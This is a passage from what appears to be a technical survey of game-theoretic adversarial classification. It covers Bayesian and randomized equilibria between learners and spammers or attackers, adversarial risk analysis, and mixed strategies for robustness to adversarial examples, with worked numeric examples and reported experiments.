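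In some games, it makes no difference who moves first. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, analyse a defender whose losses from attacks equal the attacker's gains. The defender also loses from false alarms, but the attacker can't influence those losses. The defender's mixed equilibrium strategy is therefore also its minimax strategy, so it would work just as well if the attacker knew its probabilities before choosing an attack.

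This result requires more than opposed losses. In the zero-sum version of the one-message example, the equilibrium weight was 0.360, but a learner who moves first against the same adversary chooses 0.320. The adversary's penalty for disguise causes the difference. Counting that penalty as a gain for the learner doesn't change its best response in the simultaneous game, but it does change the learner's choice when it moves first, because the message then depends on its choice of w.

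### A prior over the adversary's costs

Whoever moves first, the learner has to know what the adversary wants. Großhans and colleagues replace this knowledge with a prior, a probability distribution over the adversary's possible costs. They study regression, in which the model predicts a number and the adversary wants that number to be close to its own target. Only the adversary knows the weights c₊₁,ᵢ, which describe how much it cares about each example.

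The learner chooses one model, while the adversary's strategy specifies a change to the data for each set of cost weights the adversary might have. In a Bayesian equilibrium, the model minimises the learner's cost averaged over the prior on those weights, and each change is a best response to the model for an adversary with the corresponding weights. If the prior puts all its probability on one set of weights, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

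To add this uncertainty to the one-message example, suppose the spammer's weight on delivery is 0 or 2 with equal probability, instead of 1. A spammer with weight 0 leaves the message at 1, and one with weight 2 lowers it to about 0.618. The learner's equilibrium weight is 0.345, almost the same as the 0.346 it would use if it assumed the spammer's weight was the average, 1. In this example, the learner needs little more than a rough estimate of that average.

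In regression with a squared loss, the spread of the prior matters more. If the adversary's change makes ẋ uncertain, the learner's expected loss is

E[(w·ẋ − y)²] = (w·E[ẋ] − y)² + Var(w·ẋ)

The last term penalises weight on features that different adversaries would change differently. A learner who plans for the average adversary leaves this term out.

*A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* found this pattern on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails already converted into word frequencies and similar features. Each test used 500 emails for training and 500 for testing, and drew the adversary's actual weights 500 times from the prior. Ordinary regression and a Nash model that assumed the prior's mean had fairly low errors when the prior's variance was small, but failed when it was large. The paper also extended the uniqueness result of Großhans and colleagues,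 which covered only squared costs, to a class of smooth convex costs that can include the logistic loss.

The prior is itself a guess, and these tests don't show what happens when it is wrong, because the adversary drew its costs from exactly the distribution that the learner had assumed. Specifying a distribution over hundreds of weights also requires more knowledge than estimating the single number ρ₊₁, which was already hard. A wide prior at least makes the learner hedge, whereas a single wrong value prepares it only for an adversary that doesn't exist. But if the prior gives almost no probability to the real adversary, the learner will be unprepared for it.

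Roussillon and Loiseau show how a defender can estimate part of the prior from data. In their model, attackers come in a few types, such as fraudsters with different skills, and the defender knows what each type gains from each attack but not which type it faces. It can learn from labelled examples how common each type is and what normal behaviour looks like. Someone still has to list the types and estimate their gains, which is easier for a bank with records of past fraud than for an email provider that never sees a spammer's finances.

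### Dropping common knowledge

To compute an equilibrium of the Bayesian game, the learner must also assume that the adversary knows the learner's prior and expects the learner to play accordingly. Game theorists call such assumptions common knowledge, meaning that both players know them, know that the other knows them, and so on. Rios Insua and colleagues find common knowledge an unrealistic assumption in security, where each side tries to hide what it knows.

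They recommend adversarial risk analysis, which supports one side only. The learner treats the adversary's move as an uncertain event, much like the weather, except that it works out the probabilities by imagining the adversary's decision. In the game where the learner moves first, this takes four steps:

1. Describe what the adversary might want and believe by a probability distribution.
2. Draw one set of aims and beliefs from it and find the attack that such an adversary would choose against a given filter.
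3. Repeat this many times, and use the frequency of each attack as its probability.
4. Choose the filter with the best expected result for the learner.

The result need not be an equilibrium. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, apply the method to classifiers by simulating attackers whose aims are uncertain. For large models whose output changes smoothly with the input, they simulate the attacks during training, which avoids a lengthy simulation for each new message.

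When both sides move at the same time, the adversary's choice depends on what it expects the learner to do. The learner has to guess the adversary's beliefs about the learner, which depend on what the adversary thinks the learner believes about the adversary. Rios Insua and colleagues continue this reasoning until the learner has no information about the next level of beliefs, and then assign that level a noninformative distribution.

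In the earlier version of the word-list game, a delivered message was worth 1 to the spammer, and the learner knew that disguising list B would cost the spammer 2. Now the learner thinks that any cost K between 0 and 2 is equally likely. It also doesn't know what probability r the spammer assigns to the filter relying on list A, so it treats every value of r from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The spammer prefers to disguise A if r is greater than 1 − r − K. Averaged over r and K, the probability of this is 7/8. The learner therefore relies on list B and expects one spam message in eight to get through.

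This is much better than the worst-case learner's coin toss, which would let half the spam through. But a spammer who can predict that such a learner will choose B will disguise B whenever K is below 1. Half the spam then gets through if the learner's distribution for K is right, and all of it gets through if garbling the message actually costs the spammer nothing. The method gives the best decision for a learner whose beliefs are accurate, including its beliefs about how far ahead the adversary thinks. An equilibrium filter doesn't depend on the adversary failing to predict it, but to compute one, the learner must assume that it knows the adversary's costs or that both sides share a prior.

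### People who respond irrationally

All of these models, except the most general forms of adversarial risk analysis, assume that the people being classified choose their best response. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with three habits from prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk. People give more weight to losses than to gains, so a possible loss of $80 may affect them more than an equally likely gain of $100. They judge results against a personal reference point, such as what they expected to get. They also tend to overrate small probabilities.

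These habits can make a classifier too strict or too lenient. The school, for example, publishes a threshold of 150 books because it expects parents to buy up to 49 at 0.04 each. If parents feel the expense twice as strongly as the school assumes, they will buy at most 24, and the school will reject children from homes with 101 to 125 books that it meant to admit. Lv and colleagues call this over-defence, since the school has guarded against purchases that nobody makes. In the reverse case, under-defence, some parents with 80 books may want a place so badly that they buy 70 more, at a cost of 2.8 for a place worth 2, and the school admits children it meant to turn away.

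Lv and colleagues describe under-defence as people overshooting, or changing more than a rational person would. With a simple threshold, overshooting does no harm if the person would have crossed it anyway. For example, a family that buys 60 books when 40 would be enough gets the same decision. Overshooting does harm when it takes people across a threshold that a rational person would not have crossed.

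They also prove that a classifier trained for rational responses keeps a positive error rate when people respond differently. The proof assumes that a certain share of people near the boundary end up on the wrong side of it, so the conclusion follows almost immediately. The size of that share in practice is an empirical question. In their experiments on artificial and real data, a classifier trained with the three habits built in performed well across different patterns of behaviour.

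Existing theory already covers some of these habits. Parents who feel every expense twice as strongly behave like rational parents who face twice the price, so a school that estimated the cost from parents' behavior would get the threshold right without knowing why they behave that way. Reference points are harder to account for this way, because two families with the same number of books may respond differently depending on what they expected. Overrating probabilities matters when people are unsure whether they will be accepted, which is less common under a published rule than under a secret one.

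Individuals making rare and important decisions, such as applying for a loan or a college place, also have these habits. A spam operation, however, can send many versions of a message and keep whichever earns the most, so it may come close to a best response even if no one in it reasons well.

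## Equilibria in which the players randomise

The proof that a pure equilibrium exists assumes that each player's cost is convex in that player's own choice. The cost of a spammer who cares only about delivery is not convex. In the earlier game with one message at x = 1, this spammer's cost is 1 if the message is blocked and 0.5 if the spammer deletes the feature. A filter with any positive weight still blocks the message at ẋ = ½, and the change adds 0.125, so the cost there is 1.125. A convex cost would be at most 0.75 at that point, the average of the costs at ẋ = 0 and ẋ = 1.

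If the spammer deletes the feature with probability q and otherwise leaves the message alone, the expected cost is 1 − 0.5q, so a coin toss between the two gives 0.75. Expected cost is always linear in a player's own probabilities, and therefore convex, however irregular the underlying cost is.

Randomising can also produce an equilibrium when the spammer's options are discrete. In an earlier game, the spammer could only keep or delete a word, ρ₊₁ was 0.4, and the players' best responses cycled. Suppose the spammer keeps the word with probability q. The learner's best weight then solves w = q/(1 + exp(w)). The spammer is willing to randomise only if both options have the same cost, which requires log(1 + exp(w)) = 0.693 + 0.2. The solution is w ≈ 0.367 and q ≈ 0.90. Only the spammer randomises, because the learner's cost is strictly convex in w and so the learner has a single best weight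 against any mix.

Some games have no equilibrium even when the players can randomise, and the game with the spammer who cares only about delivery is one of them. The learner again has a single best weight against any mix of the spammer's strategies, so it never randomises. The spammer always deletes the feature if its weight is positive and always keeps it otherwise, so the players cycle as before. The extension of Nash's theorem to infinitely many pure strategies does not apply here, because it requires costs that vary continuously and this spammer's cost jumps when the weight passes zero.

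The game does have approximate equilibria, in which neither player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. If the learner sets its weight to 0.01, the spammer's best response is to delete the feature. The learner could then gain only 0.00005 by lowering its weight to 0.

### Attackers who imitate honest users

Dritsoula and colleagues count errors directly and let the learner use any classifier at all. With probability p the learner faces the adversary, who picks a behaviour v from a finite list, such as how often to access a server, and otherwise an honest user, whose behaviour follows the known distribution P. A classifier c is any rule that flags some behaviours and not others. The payoffs, which the players maximise, are

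Adversary: R(v) − c_d · [1 if c flags v, otherwise 0]

Learner: −(adversary's payoff) − ((1 − p)/p) · c_fa · (share of honest users that c flags)

R(v) is the reward from the attack, c_d the cost of detection and c_fa the cost of a false alarm. Pure equilibria rarely exist in this game. If the learner uses one fixed rule, the adversary picks the most rewarding behaviour that the rule lets through, and the learner then does better by flagging that behaviour.

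With 101 possible behaviours there are 2¹⁰¹ rules, far too many to search. But both payoffs depend on the learner's mixed strategy only through π(v), the probability of flagging each behaviour, and two conditions largely determine the equilibrium:

- The adversary must be indifferent between all the behaviours it uses, so R(v) − c_d π(v) is the same for each. The probability of detection therefore rises in step with the reward.
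- Where the learner sometimes flags a behaviour and sometimes does not, it must be indifferent too. Flagging v gains p · α(v) · c_d and loses (1 − p) · P(v) · c_fa, where α(v) is the probability that the adversary picks v. These balance when α(v) is a fixed multiple of P(v).

The adversary copies the frequencies of honest behaviour, but only among the most rewarding behaviours. The learner draws a threshold t at random and flags every behaviour with a reward of at least t. Because it needs only threshold rules, it has to consider 102 rules instead of 2¹⁰¹, including the rule that flags nothing.

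In one of their examples, a user can access a server up to 100 times, and each access is worth 1 to the adversary. Honest users access it 20 times on average, following a binomial distribution. The other values are p = 0.2, c_d = 120 and c_fa = 140. Under the two conditions, the adversary accesses the server 23 times with probability 0.12, and each larger number of times with about 4.7 times the probability that an honest user does. The learner picks each threshold from 24 to 100 with probability 1/120, and with the remaining probability, about 0.36, it flags nobody. An adversary who makes 24 accesses gains 24 and has a 1/120 chance of being detected, which is an expected loss of 1. One who makes 60 accesses gains 60 and has an expected loss of 37, so both net 23 on average.

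A fixed threshold of 24 would also hold the adversary to 23, but it would flag 19% of honest users, compared with about 0.45% for the random threshold. Counting false alarms, the learner loses about 25.5 in total with the random threshold, and about 33 with the best fixed threshold if the adversary knows it. The random threshold keeps this advantage even if the adversary learns the probabilities, as long as it doesn't see which threshold is drawn.

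It seems odd that the learner lets through more than a third of the users who make 100 accesses, since an honest user would almost never make that many. This happens because the adversary almost never makes that many either. Always flagging these users would add almost no false alarms and leave the learner barely worse off, so nobody running a real system should copy this part of the exact equilibrium.

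Dritsoula and colleagues compute the equilibrium using the fact that their game is equivalent to a zero-sum one. The learner looks for the threshold probabilities that minimise the sum of the adversary's best payoff and the expected penalty for false alarms. This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. They also give a faster method, which relies on the solution always having the form above. It tries each possible value for the lowest reward in the adversary's mix, calculates the threshold probabilities from the differences between successive rewards, and keeps the candidate that is best for the learner. The learner's payoff is the same in every equilibrium, and it cannot fall below that level whatever the adversary does, even if the adversary is an automated script that does not optimise.

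Dritsoula and colleagues also used the game to study how much a new source of data helps the learner. Their learner first observed only how often a user accessed a valuable server. It then also recorded whether an unusually large share of the user's connections failed, which is typical of someone scanning a network for weaknesses. The learner's payoff rose while the adversary was unaware of this second feature. Once the adversary knew about it, the learner lost most of that gain but still did better than with one feature.

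Letting the adversary keep its reward after detection suits a malicious app, which has already collected data by the time the store removes it. It does not suit email, as Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge, because a blocked message earns nothing. Roussillon and Loiseau find the assumption unreasonable for bank fraud too, and they let the adversary's gain when undetected, u(v), and its loss when detected, d(v), be unrelated functions of the behaviour. To hold the adversary's expected gain to G, the learner must then flag v with probability

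π(v) = (u(v) − G)/(u(v) + d(v)), or 0 if u(v) is below G.

If the spammer loses nothing when a message is blocked and G is 1, the filter must block a message worth 5 with probability 0.8 and a message worth 2 with probability 0.5. The learner only has to choose G, or one such number for each possible type of adversary, however many kinds of message there are. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that a few parameters like these are enough to describe the learner's equilibrium strategy. They also show how to fit these parameters to labelled data, with an error bound that does not depend on the number of possible behaviours.

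### Drawing the weights from a distribution

A linear filter has infinitely many possible settings, so the learner can't specify a randomised strategy by listing a probability for each. In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) start from Brückner and colleagues' static prediction game and restrict both players to families of distributions with a few parameters. The learner draws each weight from a normal distribution and chooses its mean and standard deviation. The adversary does the same for each feature of each message. Each player chooses these parameters to minimise its own expected cost, so the result is an ordinary game whose pure strategies are means and standard deviations.

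The conditions for an equilibrium to exist are close to Rosen's. The expected costs must be continuous, and the permitted means and standard deviations must form convex, compact sets. But each player's expected cost only has to be quasi-convex in that player's own means and standard deviations, meaning that on the line between any two choices, the cost never exceeds the larger of the costs at those two choices.

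Even this weaker condition does not always hold. Expected cost is linear in probabilities but not in the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, and a coin toss between two normal distributions generally does not produce another normal distribution. Restricting the players to normal distributions therefore gives up the general guarantee that mixing provides. Rota Bulò and colleagues recover this guarantee by keeping the convex losses of the original game. A weight with mean m and standard deviation s can be written as m + sz, where z is standard normal noise. For any fixed z, this is linear in m and s, so a convex cost remains convex in them, even after averaging over z.

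For uniqueness they apply Rosen's test and obtain the condition

(ρ₋₁λ₋₁ + κ₋₁)(ρ₊₁λ₊₁ + κ₊₁) > r²

As before, ρ is the strength of a player's regulariser and λ is the regulariser's smallest curvature. κ is the smallest curvature of a player's expected loss, and r bounds how strongly the players' choices affect each other's slopes. Unlike the theorem of Brückner and colleagues, this result does not require the two losses to have the same curvature. But r can be large when the permitted weights and features are large, and the regularisation then has to be strong.

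Their main example does not satisfy the condition. The random noise smooths out the kink in the hinge loss, but the filter's intercept carries no penalty, so the learner's regulariser is not strongly convex. Dropping the intercept or adding a small penalty on it would fix this, if the regularisation were also strong enough. They chose not to, arguing that strong regularisation weakens both players. A weakened adversary allows the learner to succeed with a loose boundary around legitimate data, and a weakened learner cannot draw a tight one.

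A more basic difficulty with the model is that neither player has any reason to randomise. Averaging a convex cost over noise never gives less than the cost at the mean, so at equilibrium each player should choose the smallest standard deviation allowed. In the experiments, the variance was limited to between 0.001 and 0.5 for the adversary's features, which ranged from 0 to 1, and to between 0.000001 and 0.001 for the learner's weights. Both players should end up at the lower limits. The model imposes the noise in this game, whereas in Dritsoula and colleagues' game the players randomise because they would lose by being predictable.

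Rota Bulò and colleagues tested the resulting linear filter against an ordinary support vector machine, the Nash support vector machine and the feature-deletion classifier. They set each classifier to raise false alarms on 1% of legitimate examples. An attacker who knew the weights then moved every malicious example up to a fixed distance in the direction that lowered its decision value most. In the tests on pairs of handwritten digits, one digit of each pair was treated as malicious, and all four classifiers detected almost all malicious examples before the attack. Under attack, the new filter did about as well as the Nash support vector machine at telling 1 from 3. It did about as well as the feature-deletion classifier at telling 6 from 7, where the Nash support vector machine was weaker. Across digits, spam and malware in PDF files, they report a better trade-off between missed attacks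 and false alarms than earlier secure classifiers achieved.

These tests do not show that unpredictability helps, because the attacker knew the weights and there was nothing left to conceal. The researchers chose every method's settings by simulating the same kind of attack on held-out data. This is fair to all four methods, but it makes the attack less of a surprise than a real one would be. The noise may have helped instead by making the learner train against slightly blurred versions of each attack.

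### Inputs that may move a fixed distance

Research on image classifiers usually gives the adversary a fixed budget in place of a penalty. It may move each input anywhere within a distance ε, at no cost, and it wants the classifier to be wrong. The learner's expected loss under this attack is the adversarial risk:

R_ε(w) = E[ max ℓ(w, ẋ, y) over all ẋ within distance ε of x ]

The expectation is over inputs x and labels y from the original distribution. With ε = 0 this is the ordinary risk. For a randomised classifier that draws w from a distribution μ, it becomes

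R_ε(μ) = E[ max E_{w∼μ} ℓ(w, ẋ, y) over all ẋ within distance ε of x ]

The order of the maximum and the inner expectation matters because the adversary must choose ẋ before the learner draws w. The adversary knows the distribution μ, so it picks the single ẋ that does the most harm on average.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, illustrate the benefit of mixing with three points on a line. Half of the data have the label −1 and lie at 0. The other half have the label +1 and lie at −1 or 1 with equal probability. The adversary can move each point by up to 1. The learner has two classifiers:

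f₁(x) = −x − ½, which answers +1 to the left of −½

f₂(x) = x − ½, which answers +1 to the right of ½

Without an adversary, f₁ and f₂ each misclassify one of the outer points, so each has a risk of ¼. Against f₁, the adversary moves the points at 0 to −1, where f₁ outputs +1, and moves the outer points to 0, where f₁ outputs −1. f₁ then misclassifies every point, so its adversarial risk is 1. By symmetry, the adversarial risk of f₂ is also 1.

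Suppose the learner chooses f₁ or f₂ with equal probability. The adversary still moves the outer points to 0, where both classifiers are wrong. But when a point starts at 0, the adversary can make only one classifier wrong, f₁ by moving the point to −1 or f₂ by moving it to 1. The adversary therefore succeeds half the time on that half of the data, and the adversarial risk is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾.

The adversary has to randomise too, or the learner will stop choosing its classifier by coin toss. The table gives the error rate for each classifier and each way of moving the points at 0, with the outer points always moving to 0.

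| | Points at 0 move to −1 | Points at 0 move to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner uses f₁** | 1 | ½ |
| **Learner uses f₂** | ½ | 1 |

If the adversary always moves these points to 1, the learner's best response is to always use f₁, and the error rate drops to ½. If the adversary moves them left or right with equal probability, both classifiers have an error rate of ¾, and the learner gains nothing by changing its probabilities. This game has the same structure as the word-list game, with both players randomising. Against a learner that kept its probabilities fixed, the adversary would do just as well with a fixed move for each point, but it must randomise to stop the learner from adapting.

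The same classifiers also show why counting errors is not convex. Averaging the two formulas gives the constant −½, a classifier that always answers −1 and gets half of the unaltered points wrong, while tossing a coin between them keeps the ordinary risk at ¼. (Always answering −1 has an adversarial risk of only ½, so the coin toss is the best choice only for a learner restricted to f₁ and f₂.)

### No duality gap

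Meunier and colleagues prove that the value of this game does not depend on who moves first. Let Q stand for a distribution of altered data that the adversary can produce by moving each input at most ε, at random if it likes. Then

inf over μ of max over Q of E[ℓ] = max over Q of inf over μ of E[ℓ]

On the left side, the learner commits to its probabilities and the adversary responds, while on the right side, the adversary commits to a distribution of altered data and the learner responds. With pure strategies, the left side can be larger in most games of this kind, and the difference is the duality gap. In the three-point example with only f₁ and f₂, the left side is 1 if the learner may not randomise, and the right side is ¾.

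The proof uses the fact that expected loss is linear in both the learner's distribution μ and the adversary's distribution Q. The set of distributions Q that the adversary can reach is convex and compact, so a minimax theorem by Ky Fan shows that the minimax and maximin values of the expected loss are equal. The loss must be bounded and must take the higher value wherever it jumps as the input changes. The zero-one loss meets these conditions if the classifier's output varies continuously with the input and an output of exactly 0 counts as an error.

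The theorem guarantees approximate equilibria. The adversary always has an optimal Q, and for any δ above 0 the learner has a mixture that comes within δ of the value. An exact equilibrium needs a mixture that attains the value, and there may not be one. Meunier and colleagues show that such a mixture exists if the set of classifiers is compact and the loss takes the lower value where it jumps as the classifier changes. A continuous loss meets the second condition, but the zero-one loss generally does not, because it takes the higher value. For a learner that counts errors and can adjust its weights continuously, the general theorem therefore guarantees only an approximation, much like the filter with a weight of 0.01. With a finite list of classifiers, an exact equilibrium always exists.

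If the loss is convex in the weights and the set of weights is convex, the gap is zero even without mixing. Meunier and colleagues consider this result of limited use, because earlier work showed that no convex loss is a good substitute for the zero-one loss when an adversary can move the inputs.

### Learning a mixture

With a finite list of L classifiers, the learner only has to find the probability of using each one. The adversarial risk is convex in these probabilities, so Meunier and colleagues can improve them step by step. Their algorithm finds the best attack on the current mixture, measures each classifier's loss on the attacked data, and shifts probability away from the classifiers that did badly. If losses never exceed M and the attack is accurate to within δ, the best mixture after T rounds is within

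2δ + 2M√L/√T

of the optimum. For four classifiers, M = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the second term is 0.04. The first term is the harder one to control. Finding the best attack on a mixture is NP-hard in general, even when the classifiers are linear. A second version of the algorithm replaces the exact maximum with a smooth average that gives the most weight to the most harmful of many sampled changes.

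Neither version changes the classifiers themselves, so Meunier and colleagues use another procedure for neural networks. For each batch of images, they attack the current mixture and adjust one network, picked at random, to do better on the attacked images. Every so often they adjust the probabilities instead. This is ordinary adversarial training when there is only one network, and it is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium when there are several.

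They tested it on CIFAR-10, with an adversary that could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. Mixtures of two to four networks were just over one percentage point more accurate than a single adversarially trained network on attacked images, and no less accurate on unaltered ones. Training took about four times as long with two networks, eight times with three and twelve times with four. Each result was the better of two runs, so a gain this small is not very reliable.

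In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) develop an algorithm that needs less computation and updates all the networks and their probabilities in every round. Its attacks follow the slope of the loss with some random noise added, which gives the adversary a mixed strategy as well. They prove that an idealised version, with continuous time and a full distribution over networks, approaches a mixed equilibrium at a rate of roughly 1/T. The proof does not cover the practical algorithm, which takes discrete steps with a handful of networks.

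The table gives their results. Accuracy on attacked images is against two strong attacks combined.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, one network | 80.6% | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| 2021 mixture method, two networks | 79.6% | 47.3% | 23.7% |
| 2021 mixture method, four networks | 79.2% | 47.3% | 24.2% |
| 2023 mixture method, two networks | 81.1% | 48.5% | 23.9% |
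| 2023 mixture method, four networks | 81.6% | 49.4% | 25.5% |

In these tests the earlier method's advantage on CIFAR-10 disappeared, though it kept a gain of up to one point on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. With four networks, the new method gained about two points on each dataset. On CIFAR-10 each round took 3.19 seconds, compared with 0.72 for a single network.

The choice of attack can change the ranking. A third method adds a second network trained to resist attacks on the first. On CIFAR-10 it scored 53.3%, the best result, against an attack based on the cross-entropy, which was the loss it had trained against, but 45.2%, the worst result, against an attack based on a different loss.

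It is also unclear how much of the two points comes from randomising. Four networks have four times as many parameters as one, and Xie and colleagues did not compare their mixtures with a single network of the same total size. Meunier and colleagues found that a larger type of network could be more robust whether or not they mixed it with another.

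## Whether a robust classifier has to be random

The image experiments did not settle whether randomising itself makes a classifier more robust, and two theorems seem to contradict each other. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that the game between classifier and adversary has no pure equilibrium, and that for any single classifier, some mixture does better. Pydi and Jog (2021), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, proved that a pure equilibrium exists.

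Both papers count errors and let the adversary move each input by up to a distance ε. Their other premises differ.

| | Pinot and colleagues | Pydi and Jog |
|---|---|---|
| **Classes** | Two | Two |
| **Permitted classifiers** | The sign of any continuous function | Practically any division of the inputs into two regions |
| **Data** | Both classes occur everywhere | Any two distributions |
| **Adversary's moves** | Each input goes to one new place | Identical inputs may go to different places |
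| **Adversary's payoff** | Error rate minus a penalty for moving inputs | Error rate |
| **Result** | No pure equilibrium | A pure equilibrium, exact if inputs are lists of real numbers and approximate in more general spaces |

The penalty in the first column is λ times either the share of inputs that the adversary moves or the average distance it moves them, with λ between 0 and 1.

### Needless moves

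The two results differ because of the penalty. Suppose the inputs lie on a line, with the +1 class in a bell curve to the right of 0 and the −1 class in a matching curve to the left. The classifier predicts +1 to the right of 0. If there is no penalty for moving inputs, the adversary can shift the whole +1 curve left by ε and the whole −1 curve right by ε. Many of these moves don't change the prediction, because the input starts too far from the boundary to cross it, but the adversary has no reason to avoid them. As long as the curves don't pass each other, 0 is still the best boundary and neither player can gain by changing strategy. Pinot and colleagues themselves describe this equilibrium and call it trivial and pathological.

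If moves carry any penalty, the adversary moves an input only if doing so turns a right answer into a wrong one. The classifier answers +1 in the strip just to the right of the boundary, up to a distance of ε. The adversary moves the +1 inputs in this strip across the boundary and leaves the −1 inputs, which are already misclassified. The strip then contains only −1 inputs, so the learner does better by answering −1 there. The same happens to any deterministic classifier that the adversary can attack. Without a penalty, +1 inputs from further right can refill the strip and keep +1 the optimal answer there.

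The three-point example, with the −1 class at 0 and the +1 class split between −1 and 1, has a pure equilibrium of this wasteful kind. The learner always answers −1, and the adversary moves the outer points to 0. All the data are then in one place, half from each class, so every classifier is wrong half the time. The adversary can't improve either, because every attack on a constant classifier gives an error rate of ½. If moves carry a penalty, however, the adversary leaves the outer points where they are. The learner can then do better by answering +1 near them, so these strategies are no longer an equilibrium.

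When the penalty is small, the equilibrium fails only slightly. Suppose the penalty is on the share of inputs moved, and both players keep their strategies from Pydi and Jog's equilibrium. The learner still can't gain by deviating, because the penalty doesn't depend on the classifier. The adversary can gain at most λ by giving up its needless moves. With λ = 0.01, neither player can gain more than 0.01, so the game has an approximate pure equilibrium even though it has no exact one, provided the players may use everything in the second column of the table.

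### How a penalty rewards mixing

The second theorem of Pinot and colleagues shows how to improve any classifier h₁. The learner finds its best response, h₂, to the adversary's best attack on h₁, then uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise. Penalised error is the error rate minus the adversary's penalty, after the adversary's best attack. If the penalty is on the share of inputs moved and α is above both λ and 1 − λ but below 1, the mixture has a strictly lower penalised error than h₁.

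The earlier example on the line shows why, with ε = 1, λ = 0.5 and α = 0.6. The classifier h₁ predicts +1 to the right of 0. After the attack, the strip from 0 to 1 contains only −1 inputs and the strip from −1 to 0 only +1 inputs, so h₂ reverses h₁'s predictions in these two strips and matches them elsewhere. The table shows what happens to three inputs.

| Input | Error with h₁ alone | Error with the mixture | Error with the mixture if moves were free |
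|---|---|---|---|
| +1 class, at 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| −1 class, at 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| +1 class, at 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Against h₁ alone, the adversary accepts a penalty of 0.5 to push the first input across the boundary, because this guarantees an error. Against the mixture, the same move would raise the chance of an error only from 0.4 to 0.6. Moving the second input beyond 1, where both classifiers get it wrong, would raise the chance of an error by 0.4, and so would moving the third input into the strip where h₂ gets it wrong. Mixing works here because none of these increases justifies the penalty, so the adversary leaves all three inputs in place.

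If moves carried no penalty, the adversary would make all three. The mixture would then do better than h₁ on the first input and worse on the third, so its value would depend on how many inputs of each kind there are. The recipe also helps little when the penalty is small. With λ = 0.01, α must be above 0.99, so the learner uses h₂ less than 1% of the time.

### The matching penny gap

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) shows exactly when mixing classifiers helps against an adversary whose moves carry no penalty. Its central quantity is named after matching pennies, a game with the same structure as the word-list game. An adversary facing a mixture plays such a game when it can fool each classifier individually but has to guess which one the learner will draw.

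For one labelled input and one mixture, define two probabilities:

- V is the probability that the learner draws a classifier that the adversary could fool at this input if it saw the draw first.
- S is the highest probability of an error that the adversary can achieve with a single change, chosen before the draw.

The matching penny gap is π = V − S. It is positive when the adversary can fool several of the classifiers, but not all of them with the same change. The adversarial risk of a mixture μ is then

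R_ε(μ) = E_{w∼μ}[R_ε(w)] − E[π(x, y)]

The proof is short. A single classifier's adversarial risk is the share of inputs at which the adversary can fool it. Averaging this risk over the classifiers in the mixture gives the average of V over the inputs. Against the mixture, the adversary must commit to one change per input, so the mixture's risk is the average of S. The difference between the two averages is the average gap.

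A mixture is therefore never worse than the average of its members. But the learner could use the best member alone, so the mixture helps only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the members' average risk and their lowest risk. If two equally likely classifiers have risks of 0.30 and 0.40, for example, the average gap must exceed 0.05. The most promising mixtures combine classifiers that are about equally robust but have different weaknesses.

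Gnecco Heredia and colleagues illustrate this with linear classifiers in the plane and a budget of ε = 1. Write u and v for the two coordinates. The classifiers answer +1 when their decision values are positive:

f₁ = 0.825u + 0.565v + 0.537

f₂ = −0.825u + 0.565v + 0.537

Each pair of weights forms a vector of length 1, so the size of the decision value is the distance to the boundary. A classifier is safe at an input if it classifies it correctly with a decision value of size greater than 1.

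| Input | Class | Share of data | f₁ | f₂ | V | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | +1 | 1/2 | 1.10, safe | 1.10, safe | 0 | 0 |
| (−2.7, 1.1) | −1 | 1/6 | −1.07, safe | 3.39, wrong | ½ | ½ |
| (2.7, 1.1) | −1 | 1/6 | 3.39, wrong | −1.07, safe | ½ | ½ |
| (0, −2) | −1 | 1/6 | −0.59, unsafe | −0.59, unsafe | 1 | ½ |

The last two columns are for a mixture that uses f₁ and f₂ with equal probability. Each classifier fails at two of the three −1 inputs, so each has an adversarial risk of 1/3. No linear classifier has a lower risk, because failing at (0, 1) alone gives a risk of ½, and a linear classifier that is safe there can be safe at only one of the other three inputs.

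The gap is positive only at (0, −2). The adversary can fool f₁ by moving this input up and to the right, or f₂ by moving it up and to the left. Fooling both at once would require moving the input up by at least 1.05, which is over the budget. The gap there is ½, so the average gap is 1/6 × ½ = 1/12, and the mixture has a risk of 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4. Uneven mixtures reduce the risk less. If the learner uses f₁ 90% of the time, the risk is about 0.317.

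Mixing classifiers that each have an adversarial risk of 1 can bring the risk down to 0. Suppose all the data lie at a single point with the label +1, and consider every linear classifier that predicts +1 at this point and has its boundary exactly ε away. The adversary can fool any one of them by moving the point straight to its boundary, so each has an adversarial risk of 1, but each requires a move in a different direction. If the learner draws the direction uniformly, any move the adversary commits to has zero probability of fooling the classifier drawn, so the mixture has a risk of 0. A classifier that always predicts +1 also has a risk of 0, so randomness isn't necessary in this example.

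### Replacing a random classifier with a deterministic one

That last remark holds more generally. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, with two classes and free moves, for every randomised classifier there is a deterministic one with no higher adversarial risk.

Let p(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier answers +1 to input x. Each threshold t between 0 and 1 gives a deterministic classifier that answers +1 when p(x) is above t. A learner that draws t uniformly at random answers +1 with probability p(x), so the randomised classifier is equivalent to a mixture of these threshold classifiers.

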